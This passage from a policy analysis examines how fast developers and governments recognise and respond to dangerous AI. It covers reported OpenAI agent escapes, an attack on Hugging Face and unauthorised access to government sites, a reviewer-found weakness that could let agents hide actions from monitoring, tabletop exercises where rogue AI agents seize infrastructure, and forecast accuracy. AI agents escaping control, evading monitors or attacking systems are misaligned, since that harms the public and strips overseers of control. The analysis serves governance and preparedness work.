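It's encouraging that a company with strong commercial reasons to continue stopped within days. But the August measures show that stopping does not by itself solve the problem. OpenAI used that pause to strengthen and attack its research systems, and the next escape came within weeks. The decision and implementation lags were short, but the effect lag had not ended when OpenAI resumed training.

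OpenAI also judged for itself when it was safe to restart. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that a pilot review by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, had found several new weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let agents keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed all the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this when they published their findings on 22 October.

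### What governments did

Official responses were slower and mostly aimed at finding out what had happened. The EU sent requests for information, and Australia held a hearing about the access to its health portal. An official confirmed on 30 September that the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House. The companies promised internal controls and outside audits, but the accord cannot be enforced in court.

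The accord came 70 days after OpenAI admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack, while OpenAI's first pause came almost immediately. This comparison is somewhat unfair to governments, because OpenAI had the evidence and controlled the computers, which it could stop without consulting anyone. Australia could not have responded to the Medicare case in June because it only learned of it in September. Australia's decision lag in that case should therefore start on 10 September, and OpenAI is responsible for most of the delay before then.

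Sözcü reports that OpenAI confirmed unauthorized access to websites of the US Department of Commerce and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets. OpenAI was still investigating attempts to get into a Department of Education platform.

The main benefit of the incidents for governments may have been learning what to ask. Kwon and Casper's circular problem disappears once an attack reveals that a particular internal model exists. The European Commission gained the power to demand information only in August, so it would have had little use for a warning in May, but by autumn it had both that power and a specific model to ask about.

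Requests, investigations and hearings can establish who knew what and when, but they don't stop a system that is already running, and the accord doesn't give officials the power to stop one. The Hugging Face attack lasted about three days, and everyone who could have shut the agents down worked for OpenAI. One of the outside investigators, writing on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get".

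## What crisis exercises and expert surveys show

Officials have practised responding to an AI system that its developer can't switch off, though no government has yet faced one. In a tabletop exercise, organizers describe an invented crisis to players, who take roles such as president or defence secretary and say what they would do.

### An attack by someone unknown

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise called Robot Insurgency, which RAND ran four times in 2025. Fifty people played the cabinet-level officials who advise the president on national security. Seventeen of the players were current or former US officials, and the rest were analysts from RAND and elsewhere. Each run lasted two hours and had two turns.

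In the first turn, someone has attacked driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems across the United States, and 26 people are dead in Los Angeles. Nobody knows who did it. In the second turn, about a week later, the players learn that AI agents that nobody controls carried out the attack, have spread through computer systems worldwide and are taking over factories.

The players' preferred response depended almost entirely on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to prepare for a Chinese move against Taiwan. If an AI system was responsible, they needed China's help at once to lock down networks. They couldn't do both, but they found some measures worth taking in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure. However, they didn't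 know which systems were most vulnerable, or whether the government could shut down only those.

In the second turn, every group wanted to attack the agents and cooperate with other governments, including China's, but had no plan for either. Many players thought the agents had spread so far that an effective response might be nearly impossible. If they were right, the chance for an effective response had passed before the government knew what it was fighting.

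The week's delay came from RAND's script, so it doesn't measure anything.

### Officials without a threshold

Shamir, van Soest and colleagues (2026) ran three exercises in Germany, the Netherlands and France, described in *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*. Each had 15 to 20 players, all senior officials, who acted as cabinet members. In the scenario, criminals were using a fictional model called FlowGPT for large-scale cyberattacks, and the players' own government had publicly backed and funded its developer. A competitor later released an equally capable model that anyone could download and run, so putting pressure on FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough.

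The officials had not agreed beforehand on when a wave of cyberattacks becomes a national crisis, so they spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding to it. WHO's emergency committee similarly lost a week in January 2020. The officials also had to rely on the developer's own account of its model's risks, and acting against the company would have meant admitting that the government had backed the wrong project. They wanted help from other countries, but found negotiations too slow to help during the crisis.

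This supports prearranged triggers, at least modest ones. A threshold for declaring an emergency would have spared the officials an argument, whatever they then decided to do, though the exercises don't show where to set that threshold.

### Games that cover years

Other games cover a whole takeoff. In Intelligence Rising, players lead governments and AI companies that are all trying to develop transformative AI. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw on 43 games and almost 200 hours of play between 2020 and 2024. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but had trouble making them robust. These findings come from what the lead facilitators recalled in a structured interview. The facilitators did not measure how long each group took to recognize a danger or agree on a response.

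The AI Futures Project runs an exercise based on AI 2027, its scenario of a very fast takeoff. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, Adler describes playing the AI in a group of about a dozen. Others played the US president and his chief of staff, and one man represented everyone working on AI safety. Each 30-minute round stands for a few months, during which the AI becomes more capable, including at training its successors. The rules fix the speed of the takeoff, so players can learn what they might do if AI 2027 is right, but the exercise doesn't test whether the scenario is right.

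The organizers' assumptions about politics also matter a lot. One player tried two variants of this exercise. In the first, the American government was unusually worried and competent and led an international pause, and the humans won easily. In the second, China's government had those qualities instead, and the AIs won easily because China had much less leverage. Two games are weak evidence, but they illustrate why recognition has to reach people who are able to act.

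### Why play can't measure delay

If a 30-minute round represents three months, each minute represents about three days. A player acting as president who thinks for ten minutes uses up a month of game time, but a law that would take nine months in reality can pass as soon as a player announces it. Compressed play therefore exaggerates some delays and removes others, and there is no obvious way to correct for this. RAND's exercise has a different problem, because it skips the week between the turns. In a real crisis, officials would spend that week investigating, arguing and calling their counterparts abroad.

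The script also makes recognition easier than it would be in reality. Robot Insurgency belongs to a series called "Day After AGI", so the players had a strong hint that AI might be involved. In the second turn, an expert told them who the attacker was, whereas the CIA's analysts in 1973 had to judge for themselves which of many reports mattered. On the other hand, players get two hours and no preparation, while real officials have staff, secret intelligence and people they can call. It's hard to say which effect is larger.

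The opponent is also too weak. Adler points out that his plans were probably all worse than what a real superintelligence could think of. Games that the humans win may therefore be too encouraging.

Girven, describing 52 runs of RAND's exercises across nine scenarios, says that the goal is preparedness rather than prediction, and RAND doesn't claim to measure delay. The exercises are useful for preparedness because, within two hours, players discover that they want backup systems for critical infrastructure, a confidential channel to Beijing and a list of what to disconnect first. Governments could need months or years to set these up.

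RAND has also run an exercise called Two Moonshots. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports that the players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Officials' and experts' beliefs about the speed of AI can therefore affect the response, even if those beliefs are wrong.

### What European experts expected

For *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed European experts in mid-2024. They invited 203 people, and 22 answered the first questionnaire: eight academics, seven people from NGOs and think tanks, five EU policymakers and two people from industry. Respondents rated how likely it was that AI development over the next ten years would be "too fast for governments to keep up, resulting in regulatory gaps". Eighteen thought this likely or very likely, four were neutral, and nobody thought it unlikely.

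That result is striking, but the statement is worded in a way that makes it easy to agree with. Any gap in the rules would count, even one that legislators later filled, as they did for general-purpose models in the EU AI Act. Someone could agree with the statement and still expect governments to stop a dangerous system in time. One respondent rejected the premise, arguing that laws can set expectations that any new technology must meet.

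The sample is also small, and people worried about the subject may have been more likely to reply. In a conventional Delphi study, experts see the group's answers and revise their own over several rounds. Ojanen and colleagues were more interested in the range of opinions, so they didn't ask for revisions, which makes the 81% an ordinary poll result.

The experts wanted much more AI governance than they expected to get. About 86% wanted strong global institutions for AI by the end of the decade, but only 28% thought them likely. Almost half wanted governments to severely restrict larger and more capable models for safety reasons within a few years, but only 9% expected it. So most of the pessimism is about whether governments will act on a danger, rather than whether they will notice it.

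In a second questionnaire, 84% of respondents said that enough resources for enforcement were important for keeping the AI Act up to date, while fewer said the same about its technical definitions. This worry about implementation looks justified, since the European Commission had already proposed delaying the Act's high-risk duties by the time the study appeared in December 2025.

### Forecasts checked against outcomes

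The European experts' answers can't be checked until their ten-year period ends in 2034, but some older forecasts already can be. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies prediction, held a tournament for specialists and "superforecasters", people with excellent records on other questions. Three years later it compared their forecasts with what had happened. The table gives the average probability that each group had assigned to the result AI achieved by mid-2025.

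| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Specialists |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, an exam in 57 subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Both groups expected slower progress, and the superforecasters, who were better known for accuracy, were further off. This is some evidence that even people who follow AI closely recognize its progress late. But language models caused all four surprises, so they are closer to one mistake than to four independent ones. Underestimating test scores is also different from underestimating danger, and the institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on short-term questions and how likely they thought human extinction was.

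Surveys of AI researchers have moved in the same direction. Sarma and colleagues report that the median forecast for when machines will outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, to 2047, between surveys a year apart. They also observe that people with similar training who work in the same organization and see the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. Better data would therefore not guarantee that governments recognize a threat.

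Other forecasts have been too early. AI 2027, published in April 2025, has AI automating programming in early 2027 and reaching superintelligence by the end of that year. By December 2025, the AI Futures Project had a new model that put the automation of programming several years later than its previous model had, mainly because the forecasters had lowered their estimate of how much AI would speed up research before it could do all of the work. They moved some of their dates earlier again in spring 2026.

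In 2023, the median forecast on the forecasting website Metaculus was that a "weakly general" AI would arrive around 2026. By mid-2026, the median was 2028. Part of this shift may be due to the question's criteria, which require a single system to pass a particular kind of Turing test and do well at an old video game. A capable enough system might exist for some time before anyone bothered to test it this way.

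These errors don't cancel out, because they concern different things. In the tournament, AI's test scores rose faster than people expected, while the forecasts that predicted events too early were about AI automating a whole profession or combining many abilities in one system. If this pattern continues, a trigger based on a test score would tend to go off sooner than its designers planned, and possibly well before the danger it was meant to detect.

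### What a false alarm costs

At least one alarm about AI already looks premature. In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that wrote fairly convincing paragraphs, and withheld the full version because people might use it to mass-produce fake news. It released the full model that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. The delay itself did very little harm. But many researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating, and sceptics brought up GPT-2 for years when companies warned about later models.

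How many false alarms should a government accept? Suppose that a mistaken shutdown costs 1 unit, that failing to stop a real danger costs 50, and that a shutdown always works. If the probability of real danger is p, shutting down is worthwhile when

50p > 1 − p,

which means when p is above 1/51, or about 2%. But at a probability just above 2%, about 50 of every 51 shutdowns would turn out to be unnecessary. Each decision would have been correct given what the government knew, and it would still look incompetent long before the alarm that mattered. Israel's chief of staff lost his credibility in 1973 after a single alarm.

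Limited responses, such as a short inspection, avoid much of this problem. The 111 false alerts before the Soviet test led only to more laboratory work and did far less harm than the swine flu vaccinations of 1976.

A long pause, however, could let rivals get ahead, especially if it applied to only one country's companies. At the rate in Chan and colleagues' model, a rival that kept working for three months would make its software about 59% better while the paused companies made no progress. If the alarm was false, the government would have helped a competitor, perhaps a less careful one, with no benefit in return.

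Some false alarms could be disastrous. On 9 November 1979, computers at the American air defence headquarters showed a massive Soviet missile attack because data from an exercise had got into the live system. Officers checked the satellites and radars, which showed no missiles, and called off the alert within minutes. In Robot Insurgency, the players had no independent way to check who had attacked them. They also said that uncertainty about further attacks would push them towards more aggressive responses. A real government in that position could correctly conclude that it was under attack but misidentify the attacker, and prepare for war with China because of something an AI system had done. Accepting weaker evidence to shorten its recognition lag would make this mistake more likely.
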